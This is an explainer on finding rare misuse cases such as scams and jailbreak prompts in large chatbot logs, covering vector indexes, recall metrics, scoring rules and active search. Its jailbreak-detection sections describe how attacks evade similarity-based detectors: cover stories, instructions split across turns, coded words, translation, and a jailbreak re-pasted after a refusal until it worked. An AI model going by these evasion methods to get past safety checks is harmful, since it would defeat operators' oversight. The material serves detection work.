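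Graph indexes can also lose records permanently. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) shows that when new vectors replace deleted ones, some of the remaining vectors can end up with no links pointing to them. These vectors stay in the index, but practically no search can reach them. A company that deletes records at users' request should therefore rebuild such an index periodically.

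Both kinds of index have settings that trade speed for accuracy. The table gives the values that *Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used to get average accuracies between 70% and 95% on collections of about 10 million vectors.

| Index | Setting | Values | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | lists in total | 4,000–10,000 | shorter lists, but more centres to compare |
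| IVF | lists read per query | 6–200 | more neighbours found, slower search |
| HNSW | links per vector (M) | 16–32 | more neighbours found, more memory, slower building |
| HNSW | length of the search queue | 20–512 | more neighbours found, slower search |

The company can change the number of lists read and the queue length for each query. Low values work well for browsing and high ones for investigations.

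### Neighbour recall and recall of cases

The accuracy figures above all measure neighbour recall. If the k true nearest neighbours of a query form the set T and the index returns the set R, also of size k, then

neighbour recall = |T ∩ R| / k

An index with 95% neighbour recall returns 95 of the 100 nearest vectors on average. Neighbour recall does not directly measure how many harmful or failure cases the search finds.

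Suppose investigators search a log containing 1,000 cases for the 1,000 nearest neighbours of one seed, and 40 of the true neighbours are cases. An index with 95% neighbour recall misses 50 of those neighbours. If the misses are random, it finds about 38 of the 40 cases, but it could miss all 40. Even exact search would find only 40, or 4% of the cases in the log. The other 960 are not among the seed's 1,000 nearest neighbours, perhaps because they tell a different story or are in another language, so a more accurate index would not find them. Asking for 10,000 neighbours from a less accurate index may well find more cases than asking for 1,000 from a perfect one.

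Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, argues that developers give up too much to get high neighbour recall. In tests on four image collections, the share of retrieved images with the right label barely changed as neighbour recall fell to 40%. The index replaced the missing neighbours with others almost as close, and these usually had the same label. This is encouraging for common categories, but each collection has only ten classes, so many other images had the right label. If only one record in 100,000 is a scam, the index will probably replace a missed scam with an innocent conversation.

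### Failures hidden by the average

Neighbour recall is normally an average over many queries, and some queries do far worse than the average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tuned DiskANN to an average recall of 90% on a collection of web passages. It returned all ten true neighbours for 76.6% of queries and none for 4.8%. In the failed HNSW queries they examined, the search had gone to the wrong part of the graph and stopped there because no link led closer to the query. Inverted lists missed all ten neighbours much less often because they search several separate regions, but they also found all ten less often.

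At a 4.8% failure rate, investigators who search from five seeds have a 22% chance that at least one seed gets none of its true neighbours, assuming failures are independent. They could not detect this from the results, because the index still returns a full list.

Searches are most likely to miss neighbours when the query is unusual. Jääsaari and colleagues measured how clearly each query's neighbours stood out from the rest of the collection. With indexes set to find at least 90% of neighbours on average, one clustering method found nearly all the neighbours of the 100 easiest queries but only 73% for the 100 hardest in a collection of scientific texts. Nobody seems to have measured whether misuse cases are hard queries in this sense. Some plausibly are, such as a scam in a language few users write in, because its vector may lie far from any dense group.

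The type of query also matters. A seed taken from the log resembles the stored records, but a one-line description typed by an investigator may not. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average neighbour recall of 99%, using stored vectors as test queries. They then tried other kinds of queries, such as text queries for images and real questions for text passages. Between 51% and 99.6% of these queries had recall below 99%. Tuning the indexes with 1,000 real queries mostly solved the problem where the indexes could still reach the target. Replacing data also left more queries below target. For an inverted-list index, the share rose from 13.5% to 22.3% after five rounds that each replaced a tenth of the data.

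Loh and Lee's own method limits the chance of failure for each query. It computes exact distances to some promising vectors, then checks a compressed code for every other vector and discards those that almost certainly lie further away. Because it checks every vector, it can't overlook a whole region. It was 26 times faster than exact search when handling many queries together, and took about 2.5 times as long as HNSW for a single query. The extra time over HNSW seems worthwhile for an investigation. A company that already has an ordinary index can run an exact search for its few seeds and see what the index missed.

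### Duplicates, hubs, filters and new models

Even an accurate list of nearest neighbours is little help to reviewers if the records are all nearly the same. Suppose one scammer pasted the same request into 300 conversations, changing only the victim's name. A search from any of them for the 100 nearest neighbours will return only copies. The company can group records whose vectors are almost identical, show one from each group and ask the index for more neighbours until the list has enough groups. It should keep the others linked to the one shown, because each may involve a different victim. Grouping can also hide a harmful case, because a long template with one harmful line added may have almost the same vector as the harmless original.

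Some records turn up in the results of many unrelated searches. *scikit-hubness* (2019) calls these hubs, and calls records that are never among another record's nearest neighbours antihubs. Both become more common as vectors gain dimensions. According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), one cause of hubs is that vectors near the centre of a collection are closer to everything else. In a chat log, a hub might be a bland request to rewrite a message. If a harmful or failure case is an antihub, no search from another record will return it, however accurate the index is.

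One correction is to subtract each record's average similarity to a random sample of queries. If the bland request scores 0.80 against the seed but averages 0.75 against the sample, its corrected score is 0.05. A scam that scores 0.70 against the seed and averages 0.40 gets 0.30, so it now ranks above the bland request. Most of the recent evidence for such corrections comes from matching images with text, so a company should test them on its own log.

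A filter by date or product can be applied before or after the search. If it is applied afterwards, a filter that one record in 1,000 passes will leave about one result from a list of 1,000 neighbours. If it is applied first, the search can be exact, comparing the query with every remaining record. Douze and colleagues filtered first when fewer than about 3 in 10,000 records would pass, which in the example log is 30,000 conversations. For an investigation, exact search remains practical with far larger subsets. One product's records from a single week might number a million, and their vectors would take up only 4 GB.

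Changing the embedding model is more disruptive. Two models place the same text at unrelated positions, so comparing a seed's new vector with the log's old ones is meaningless. The company has to embed all 100 million conversations and the seeds again, rebuild the index, and choose new similarity cutoffs. It can keep the old index running until the new one is ready, but it has to store both in the meantime. Before switching, it should check that the new model still places known cases near one another, since a model with better general scores may be worse at grouping one kind of misuse.

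### WildVis

WildVis (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a public tool for searching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of about a million real chatbot conversations each. It has two parts, a search page with filters and a map of embeddings.

The search page uses a conventional text index. Users can search for a phrase and filter by language, country, model, number of turns or a scrambled version of the user's IP address. A keyword search took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 1,149 seconds for a simple program that read every conversation. The page retrieves at most 10,000 matches per search, so a search for a common word will not return every match.

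The map shows each conversation as a dot, with similar ones close together. The team embedded only the first user message, because embedding whole conversations had given less intuitive clusters, and then reduced each vector to two coordinates. Some clusters on a single map reflected language rather than subject, so they also made a separate map for each language. By default, the map displays only 1,500 randomly chosen conversations per collection, so it will probably miss a rare case. It did show one large repetitive group in WildChat, of users asking for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In a similarity search, a group like that could fill a result list with near-duplicates.

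Deng and colleagues found the misuse through the search page. They searched for a phrase quoted in an earlier study of journalists who had used the chatbot to rewrite other people's articles, and got one result. Clicking on its scrambled IP address brought up all 15 conversations that the study had analysed. Another search, for "Visa Officer" with a filter for personal information, led them to a user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' sensitive details.

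WildVis cannot find the nearest neighbours of a chosen conversation, but adding this function would be easy at this scale. With 1,024 numbers per vector, two million conversations take up about 8 GB, and an exact search would take a fraction of a second. Investigators could then start from the journalist's conversation and look for other users who made the same request in different words. They would still need the IP filter to find the same user's conversations on other subjects.

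## Ranking records from a handful of examples

A search from five seeds gives five lists of neighbours, but reviewers need one list with the most likely cases at the top. Investigators can choose among several rules for combining the seeds, and the resulting rankings differ most when the seeds are dissimilar.

Suppose three of the company's five seeds are demands for an invented customs fee on a parcel and the other two are romance scams. To keep the arithmetic short, let each vector have only three numbers, which measure how much the record concerns parcels, how much it concerns love, and how much the writer poses as someone else. Every vector has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. The parcel seeds are all at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the romance seeds are both at (0, 0.8, 0.6).

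### Four scoring rules

The nearest-seed rule scores a record x by its similarity to whichever seed it most resembles:

score(x) = max (x · s)

where the maximum is over the seeds s. A record has to resemble only one seed, so a romance scam loses nothing because most of the seeds are about parcels. The drawback is that an innocent record close to any one seed also scores highly.

The average rule computes the mean m of the seed vectors and scores each record by cos(x, m). Averaging smooths out differences between individual seeds, which works well if the seeds are all similar. Here m is (0.48, 0.32, 0.6), a point between the two groups, where there are no seeds.

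Rocchio's rule also uses negatives, which are records that reviewers have read and rejected. The SMART search system popularised it around 1970, according to the online textbook of Stanford NLP (2008), a language-processing research group. The rule builds a new query vector:

q = αq₀ + β mean(C) − γ mean(N)

Here q₀ is the searcher's original query, C is the set of known cases, N is the set of negatives, and α, β and γ are weights the searcher chooses. An investigation that starts from seeds has no typed query, so α is 0. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.5, and reviewers have rejected a parcel notice at (1, 0, 0) and a love letter at (0, 1, 0). Then q is (0.23, 0.07, 0.6), and the search ranks records by similarity to q.

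Logistic regression learns a weight for each number in the vector and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(case | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the seeds get high probabilities and the negatives get low ones. With the five seeds, the two negatives and almost no penalty on large weights, the weights end up in the proportion (−1, −1, 6), with b at −0.9 on the same scale. Parcels and love therefore lower a record's score slightly, while posing as someone else raises it a lot.

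The table shows scores for two scams and two innocent records. The last column gives w · x + b, which ranks records in the same order as the probability.

| Record | Vector | Case? | Nearest seed | Average | Rocchio | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded romance scam | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | yes | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| Fake tax demand | (0, 0, 1) | yes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
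| Real courier's customs notice | (0.92, 0, 0.38) | no | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Story of a couple arguing over a parcel | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | no | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.2 |

The nearest-seed rule ranks the courier's notice first because the notice closely resembles the parcel seeds. The average rule ranks the short story first because the story mixes parcels and love, as the average of the seeds does, although no single seed does. Both rules put the fake tax demand last. Rocchio's rule and logistic regression rank the two scams highest because the negatives include innocent records that mention parcels and love. Rocchio's ranking depends on its weights, however, and with γ at 0.15 it would still put the story first, as the average rule does.

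The example makes the rules that use negatives look better than they are, because one of its three numbers measures exactly what the cases have in common. In a real embedding of 1,024 numbers, any sign of a false identity is mixed up with topic and style, and many different sets of weights would fit the seven labels perfectly. A stronger penalty on large weights makes the choice among these sets more stable, but it gives no way to tell which set will find the other 995 cases.

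Rocchio's rule treats the relevant documents as a single cluster and works less well when they form several, according to Stanford NLP's *When does relevance feedback work*. According to the group's textbook, positive examples are much more useful than negative ones, and many systems use only positives. That advice comes from ordinary document search, but in a search for rare cases, nearly every record that reviewers read at first will be negative. Those records show how the seeds differ from the most similar irrelevant records. One old variant of the rule subtracts only the highest-ranked rejected record, which seems well suited to finding rare cases.

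Averaging each group of seeds separately is a compromise between using the nearest seed and averaging all of them. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) clusters the harmful and benign examples separately and uses the cluster averages as prototypes. Its score depends on how much more similar a record is to the nearest harmful prototype than to the nearest benign one. If the prototypes are the average of each seed group and each individual negative, the differences in similarity are 0.36 for the romance scam, 0.60 for the tax demand, 0.05 for the courier's notice and 0.07 for the story. This ranks both scams well above the other two records without fitting any weights. With five seeds, investigators can form the groups by reading them.

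### Learning from positive and unlabelled records

At the start of a search, the company has seeds but no negatives. It can label a random sample of the log as negative and train a classifier on the sample and the seeds. Cases are so rare that almost all of these labels will be right. But random negatives are too easy, because a classifier can separate scams from recipes and homework without learning to separate scams from unpaid invoices.

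Statisticians call this setting positive-unlabelled learning. The usual assumption, in the survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, is that every case has the same chance c of becoming a seed, whatever its content. It follows that

P(seed | x) = c × P(case | x)

A classifier trained to separate seeds from everything else estimates the left-hand side. Since c is constant, sorting by that estimate gives the same order as sorting by the probability that a record is a case. In the example, c is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so a record with a 0.1% chance of being a seed has a 20% chance of being a case. The company doesn't know c but doesn't need it to rank records. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests labelling a small random sample to estimate the share of cases, but at this prevalence a small sample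 would contain no cases.

The assumption is doubtful for a misuse search. The five seeds came from a victim's complaint and a partner's tip, and some victims are much more likely to complain than others. Suppose a parcel message has a 50% chance of being a scam, and victims report 2% of parcel scams. The message then has a 1% chance of being a seed. Suppose a romance message has a 90% chance of being a scam, but victims report only 0.1% of romance scams because they are embarrassed. Its chance of being a seed is 0.09%. The classifier will rank the parcel message far above the romance message, even though the romance message is more likely to be a scam.

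Bekker and Davis show that biased seed selection preserves the ranking if a record's chance of becoming a seed depends only on how obviously it is a case, and rises with it. Obvious cases then get even higher scores, but the order stays the same. The ranking goes wrong when reporting depends on something else, such as language or the type of story. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) offers a statistical test for whether content affected which cases received labels, but five seeds would give any such test very little data. Investigators can learn more by asking how each seed reached them and what kinds of case would never have come in that way.

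### Synthetic seeds and word matching

A language model can write examples to fill such gaps. Given the seeds and the definition of a case, it could rewrite a scam as a landlord's demand for a deposit, or translate it into Portuguese. The idea comes from HyDE, a search method in which a model answers a query with invented documents and the system searches for real documents like them. In *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, Jedidi and Lin (2026) had a model write eight documents per query, then combined their vectors with the query's, either by averaging or by Rocchio's rule. Across 13 search tasks, using only model-written documents as feedback gave the best results for the resources used.

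They also found that real documents retrieved with HyDE worked better as feedback than the invented documents, improving results by 3.6% with BM25, the keyword method. So investigators should probably use synthetic seeds to find real records, check those, and search again from the confirmed cases. Synthetic seeds also reflect the model's assumptions about what a scam looks like, and a model may refuse to write one. It seems unwise to average many synthetic seeds with the five real ones, because the real ones would then have little effect on the average. Searching from each synthetic seed separately avoids this.

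Given the same extra text as feedback, BM25, a word-matching method, beat an embedding model by as much as 8.5%, although it had started out 10% worse. None of the tasks involved misuse, but word matching is still worth keeping for log searches because scammers reuse payment handles, gift-card brands and whole sentences. An embedding may barely reflect a string of digits that would identify the sender.

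The scores from BM25 and from cosine similarity are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each record's position in each list:

RRF(x) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank(x))

A record's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists it appears in, where 60 is the conventional constant. A record ranked 40th by both vectors and words scores 2/100 = 0.020, while one ranked 5th by vectors and 400th by words scores about 0.018. The same formula can merge the separate lists from several seeds.

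Fusion favors records that rank well in both lists, which can hurt a search for unusual cases. A reworded scam that comes first in the vector list but shares no words with the seeds scores 1/61, or 0.016. Any record in the top 61 of both lists will rank above it, even a routine payment reminder. Reviewers should therefore read the first few hundred records of each list as well as the merged one.

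### Measuring a ranking

Precision at k is the share of the top k records that are cases. Recall at a budget of B is the share of all cases that appear in the top B, where B is the number of records that reviewers can afford to read. Average precision takes the precision at the position of each case and averages over all the cases:

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k)

where R is the total number of cases, the sum is over the positions k that hold a case, and P(k) is the precision at k. If a log's only three cases are at positions 1, 3 and 10, then the precisions there are 1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.66. Precision at 5 is 40% and recall at a budget of 5 is 67%.

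Recall at the review budget suits this task best. If reviewers will read 10,000 records, a case's position within those records matters little, but they will miss any case ranked lower. Average precision weights early positions much more heavily, which is useful mainly when the budget isn't fixed yet. Calculating recall requires a separate estimate of the total number of cases, but two rankings can be compared without it, because the one with more cases in its top 10,000 has the higher recall.

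Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case ranks above a randomly chosen non-case. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example log, an area of 0.99 still means that about a million non-cases rank above each case, on average.

A ranking with a higher ROC area can be less useful to reviewers who read only the top 10,000 conversations. In one invented ranking, all 1,000 cases come directly after a million innocent conversations. Its ROC area is 0.99, but the reviewers find no cases. A second invented ranking puts 600 cases at the top and scatters the other 400 at random. Its ROC area is only 0.80, but the reviewers find 60% of the cases.

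Something similar happens with real data. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) applied the nearest-seed rule with 13,811 English attack prompts as seeds. They tested it on four collections of safe and unsafe prompts and measured the share of unsafe prompts that the rule caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of safe ones. These are the results in English.

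| Test collection | ROC area | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety, the source of the seeds | 0.83 | 25.6% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.99 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3.3% |

The last two collections have the same ROC area, but the rule caught seven times as large a share in one as in the other. JailbreakBench has only 200 prompts, so its figure is rough. Even a 1% limit on false alarms is far too loose for the example log, where it would allow a million of them.

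Investigators can also overestimate how well a search works by counting the seeds among its results. Because the seeds rank near the top, including them can make feedback appear to raise average precision by around 50%, according to Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of relevance feedback strategies*. A fairer test is to hide one seed, rank the log using the other four, and check where the hidden seed ranks. This is still too easy if one of the other four closely matches the hidden seed. Hiding a whole group of similar seeds makes the test harder. With only the parcel seeds, the romance seeds score 0.36 under the nearest-seed rule, far below the real courier's notice at 0.97.

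### Tests on jailbreak prompts

Most of the evidence on these rules comes from jailbreak prompts, which users write to get a model past its safety training. Researchers have large public collections of these prompts, and many users copy jailbreaks from one another, so ranking by similarity should work relatively well on them.

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early tool that applied the nearest-seed rule to chat logs. For each user message, it displays the highest similarity to any of 666 jailbreak prompts collected by earlier researchers. Analysts first filter the conversations, for example by whether OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the replies, and then explore a map of the results alongside the known prompts.

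One expert used moderation flags to filter LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 399 GPT-4 conversations, then noticed a group on a map that lay apart from the known jailbreaks. Of the 28 conversations in the group, 25 had harmful replies, and many opened with similar wording that didn't match the strategy of the known prompts. The expert used similarity only after finding the group, to check that the prompt was new. Another expert found a user who had pasted in the same prompt after a refusal and succeeded the second time. The repeated messages had identical similarity scores, which made the repetition easy to see.

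Eight of the nine experts agreed that the tool made jailbreak prompts easy to identify. The study shows that analysts can find new jailbreaks this way, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure how many the tool missed.

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) compared looking up the nearest labelled example with training a classifier on embeddings. The dataset had about 17,000 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. On the test set, the look-up caught 88% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other prompts. The best classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 78% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. Its F1 score was 0.83, against 0.79 for the look-up. The classifier's main advantage was fewer false alarms, which matters more as cases get rarer.

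On other collections, the same forest had an F1 score of 0.96 on JailbreakHub but 0.28 on ToxicChat, where it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. JailbreakHub comes from the same study as most of the training data, so the forest probably scored well there because the prompts resembled those it was trained on. ToxicChat may be the better guide for a company searching its own log, because the cases the company hasn't found yet are likely to differ from those it has.

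A classifier that does well in ordinary tests can do worse on data from a new source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train logistic regression to detect attacks from language models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. In ordinary tests, which mix prompts from every dataset into both the training and the test data, the ROC area was 0.996 for one model. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the area fell to 0.912. The classifier caught 99% of attacks in one unseen dataset and 43% in another. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between the two kinds of test.

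Part of the problem may be that a classifier can learn where a prompt came from. Another of Fomin's classifiers correctly identified the source dataset for 97% of prompts. In a log search, if all five seeds come from the mobile app and the negatives come from the whole log, logistic regression may learn to recognise short messages typed on a phone. Taking the negatives from the same product, language and period as the seeds removes some of these shortcuts.

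Qiu and Li tested whether a better embedding makes the choice of rule less important. They fine-tuned an embedding model to pull harmful examples together and push benign ones away. On one collection, WildGuardMix, this raised the accuracy of their prototype rule by 15 points to 94.1%, close to logistic regression at 94.4%. But on other collections, accuracy averaged only 72% for prototypes and 70% for logistic regression. They also fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, which a company with five seeds wouldn't have.

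Adding seeds also produces more false positives. With a fixed similarity cutoff, Alanova and colleagues caught 95% of the unsafe English prompts in their first collection using a quarter of their seeds and 98% using all of them, but the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged rose from 63% to 80%. Each new seed gives safe records another chance to match, so a cutoff that worked for five seeds will be too low for 500.

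### Why disguised cases rank low

In a log this large, a small drop in similarity can move a case down the ranking by thousands of places. If the similarities of innocent conversations to a seed follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 30 of the 100 million score above 0.8, about 3,200 above 0.7 and about 135,000 above 0.6. A scam that closely copies the seed and scores 0.8 will be near the top of the list. If a different story lowers its score to 0.6, a reviewer who reads only the top 10,000 conversations will miss it.

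Embeddings mostly group text by topic, so a harmful request presented as fiction or office work ends up closer to the many innocent records of that kind. The same thing happens when nobody is trying to hide, because scammers working independently tell different stories.

In tests on jailbreaks, translating the prompts reduced detection much less than variety among the attacks did, at least with an embedding model trained on many languages. Alanova and colleagues translated their test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and still caught 79% to 88% of those in the collection where most attacks followed standard templates. In Aegis 2.0, the most varied collection, they caught no more than about 6% in any language.

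Spreading a request over several messages can also make a case look less like the seeds. Qiu and Li tested their prototype rule on attacks that use coded words and divide the instructions between turns. When they scored each message alone, they classified 77% of conversations correctly. Scoring each message together with the user's earlier ones raised this to 89%, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms. The remaining false alarms all came from harmless conversations that contained harmful-sounding words. The rule flagged 45% of those, so vocabulary evidently still had a strong influence on the score.

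A model's internal activations may contain signs of harm that a general embedding lacks. In tests on models that take both images and text, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that, on attacks of a type absent from training, classifiers on general embeddings did worse than methods using the target model's internal states. But Fomin's results show that classifiers on activations can also fail on unfamiliar data. And a company that didn't store the activations would have to run its whole log through the model again to use them.

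For most companies, the more practical remedy is to add a few disguised cases as seeds. The first example of each cover story can come from a user report or be written synthetically. A disguised case that scores 0.6 against the original seeds may score 0.9 against a seed with the same cover story.

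## Labelling in rounds to find more cases

Active search alternates between labelling and searching, so each case that reviewers confirm helps find others. The company trains a classifier on the labels it has, scores the log and sends a batch of records to reviewers. It then retrains the classifier with their labels and scores the log again, repeating the process until the labelling budget runs out or an estimate of recall suggests that few cases remain.

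For the example log, suppose investigators start with the five seeds and 95 random conversations that they have checked and rejected. If they can label 2,000 conversations in total, including these 100, they have enough left for 19 rounds of 100. At a minute per conversation, each round takes one reviewer an hour and 40 minutes. Retraining a logistic regression takes a fraction of a second, so smaller batches would add almost no computing time, and each label would sooner affect which conversations are chosen for review. Large batches are mainly useful for letting several reviewers work in parallel.

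### Choosing the next batch

The greedy rule is to label the records with the highest P(case | x). By the model's estimate, this gives each label the best chance of finding a case immediately.

Uncertainty sampling instead picks the records the model is least sure about. The usual measure of uncertainty for a record with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Labelling records near 0.5 helps locate the border between cases and non-cases, so this rule suits a company that wants a good filter. But a company that wants to find scams would use many of its labels on records it expects to reject.

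Labelling the most uncertain conversations wastes more effort than their scores would lead you to expect, because one in 20 of the starting labels is a case, compared with one in 100,000 conversations in the log. If the model's scores are accurate for the starting mix, a score of 0.5 means that conversations like this are 19 times as common among cases as among non-cases. In the log, such a conversation has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a case. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a chance of about 2%, and only a score close to 0.9999 gives better than even odds. The 100 highest-scoring conversations may well reach that, but a batch of the most uncertain ones would contain almost no cases.

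Other rules try to make the batch varied or representative. Information density multiplies a record's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other candidates, which favours uncertain records that resemble many others. Greedy k-centres does not use the predictions and picks records that cover the whole pool as evenly as possible. Coleman and colleagues found that it never beat random sampling in their tests. Rare cases take up a tiny part of the pool, so covering it evenly puts nearly all the labels on other records.

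### When greed stays in one cluster

Suppose the greedy rule's first batch consists of 60 parcel scams and 40 real courier notices. Two of the five original seeds were romance scams, so their share of the known cases falls from 40% to 3% (two of 65). Logistic regression minimises total error over all the labels, so it can reach a low error by fitting the parcel scams closely, even if it fits the two romance scams poorly. Romance scams then fall in the ranking, and the next batch contains even more parcel messages. Reviewers may not notice the problem, because they keep finding cases.

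The parcel scams will eventually run out and the model will return other cases, but a large group can use up the budget first. Three hundred copies of one pasted request would fill three batches, and reviewers would learn very little after the first few. Grouping near-duplicates prevents this. Investigators can protect the romance seeds by giving each kind of scam the same total weight in training, or by fitting a separate model for each kind and reserving part of every batch for it.

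These remedies only work for kinds of scam that investigators already know about. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online comments that also labels in waves, uses two safeguards that need no such knowledge. One is tempering, which pulls a prediction towards 0.5 when the model has little evidence for it. If the classifier's raw score for a record is μ and the variance of that score is v, the usual approximation is

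P(case | x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πv/8)))

A raw score of −4 normally corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Tempering raises this to 3% for a familiar kind of record, with a variance of 1, and to 14% for an unfamiliar kind, with a variance of 10. The unfamiliar record moves up the ranking because the model was trained on too few similar records to justify a very low probability.

The other safeguard is to draw a fixed share of each wave uniformly at random, so that every comment has some chance of being labelled even if the model is wrongly sure about it. Random draws are valuable for measurement, but they would find almost nothing in the example log. If ten records in each batch were random, we would expect them to add a case in only one batch in 10,000. Tempering is more promising for a search, but most unfamiliar conversations are harmless, so it seems sensible to use tempered scores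 for only a small part of each batch.

### Looking ahead to the remaining labels

Bayesian active search treats the whole budget as one planning problem. Before choosing a record, it asks how many cases the remaining labels would find under each possible answer. With p as the record's probability of being a case, its score is

score(x) = p + p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀

Here V₁ is the expected number of cases found with the remaining labels if x is a case, and V₀ is the expected number if it isn't. The greedy rule uses only the first p.

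Calculating V₁ and V₀ exactly would require planning every later choice for every possible sequence of answers, and the number of sequences doubles with each label. A practical shortcut is to assume that all the remaining labels go to one batch straight after this record. V₁ and V₀ are then the sums of the highest probabilities after the model is updated with the answer.

Suppose we can label only ten more messages. The log contains many messages about parcels, each with a 50% chance of being a scam, and labelling one reveals nothing about the rest. It also contains 50 nearly identical messages about rental deposits, each with a 30% chance. Finding that one of these is a scam raises the chance for each of the others to 90%.

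The greedy rule labels ten parcel messages and expects to find five cases. Suppose investigators label a deposit message first. If it is a case, they would carry on with deposit messages, so V₁ is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. If it is not, they would go back to parcels, so V₀ is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The deposit message therefore scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 8.1 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.88, which makes it the better choice even though it is less likely to be a case. With only two labels left, it would score 0.92 against 1 for the parcels, and the greedy choice would be better. Looking ahead therefore leads to more exploration early in a search and less as the budget runs out.

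Coleman and colleagues note that earlier work on active search concentrated on problems such as drug discovery, where datasets are small and each label is very expensive. On a log of 100 million records, calculating how both possible labels for each record would change every other record's probability takes about 20 quadrillion updates. With a shortlist of 10,000 candidates, it takes 200 million, which is easy. However, a shortlist will leave out any group that the model gives a very low probability. Looking ahead would not lead us to label such a group anyway. If the deposit messages had a one in a million chance instead of 30%, the possible reward would be too small to justify a label.

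### SEALS

SEALS (Similarity search for Efficient Active Learning and Search), the method behind Coleman and colleagues' image tests, scores only the neighbours of labelled records. Its steps are:

1. Embed the starting records and store them with their labels.
2. Look up the k nearest neighbours of every labelled record, including the negatives, and merge them into one pool.
3. Train the classifier on all the labelled records.
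4. Score every record in the pool and take the one that the selection rule ranks highest.
5. Get its label and add it to the labelled set.
6. Remove it from the pool and add its own k nearest neighbours.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the batch is full, then return to step 3. Stop when the budget runs out.

Ordinary active search differs only in steps 2 and 6, because its pool is the entire unlabelled collection. With SEALS, the pool holds at most k records per label. For k = 100 and 2,000 labels, the limit is 200,000 records, or 0.2% of the example log, and overlap between neighbours makes the actual pool smaller.

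Coleman and colleagues started each search with five positive images and 95 random negatives. They used a logistic regression classifier, labelled 100 images per round up to a budget of 2,000, and ran each experiment five times. For ImageNet, they hid 500 of the 1,000 classes while training the embedding model, then searched for 450 of those hidden classes in a pool of about 640,000 images. OpenImages was harder, with 153 concepts among 6.8 million images. The table gives the average recall after 2,000 labels, with k = 100.

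| Collection | Selection rule | Recall, full scan | Recall, SEALS | Share of images SEALS considered | Time, full scan | Time, SEALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | most likely | 74.5% | 74.2% | 6.0% | 43 s | 12 s |
| ImageNet | most uncertain | 57.2% | 56.9% | 6.6% | 45 s | 12 s |
| ImageNet | information density | 50.8% | 50.9% | 6.9% | 4,655 s | 105 s |
| OpenImages | most likely | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.8% | 285 s | 82 s |
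| OpenImages | most uncertain | 35.0% | 35.1% | 0.8% | 295 s | 81 s |
| OpenImages | information density | not finished | 29.3% | 0.9% | over 24 hours | 130 s |

Restricting the search to neighbours barely reduced recall, but it did little to find the cases by itself. On ImageNet, picking images at random from the pool of neighbours raised recall by less than one percentage point over picking them from the whole collection. The selection rule had a larger effect. The greedy rule reached 74.2% recall on ImageNet, about 17 points more than uncertainty sampling. In a class of 1,300 images, that is about 960 positives found, so nearly half of all the labels went to positives.

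The two rules tied on OpenImages, perhaps because the model gave hardly any image a probability above 0.5, so the images it ranked highest were also the ones it was most uncertain about. Some of these concepts had about 6,000 images, and labelling 2,000 images could find at most a third of them, so the recall of 35% is better than it looks.

The company in the example does not need SEALS. A server can scan all 100 million vectors in about four seconds, so scoring the whole log in each of the 19 rounds would take little more than a minute in total. SEALS is more useful for larger logs. Coleman and colleagues also tested it on 10 billion public images. Hired annotators labelled images as the search selected them, and k was 1,000 or 10,000.

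After 1,500 labels, uncertainty sampling with SEALS produced a classifier with a mean average precision of 0.504, compared with 0.508 for a full scan. SEALS considered about 0.1% of the images. It selected each batch in seconds on one 24-core machine, while the full scan took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. SEALS also found about a hundred times as many positives as random sampling. Its recall is unknown because nobody had labelled the other images.

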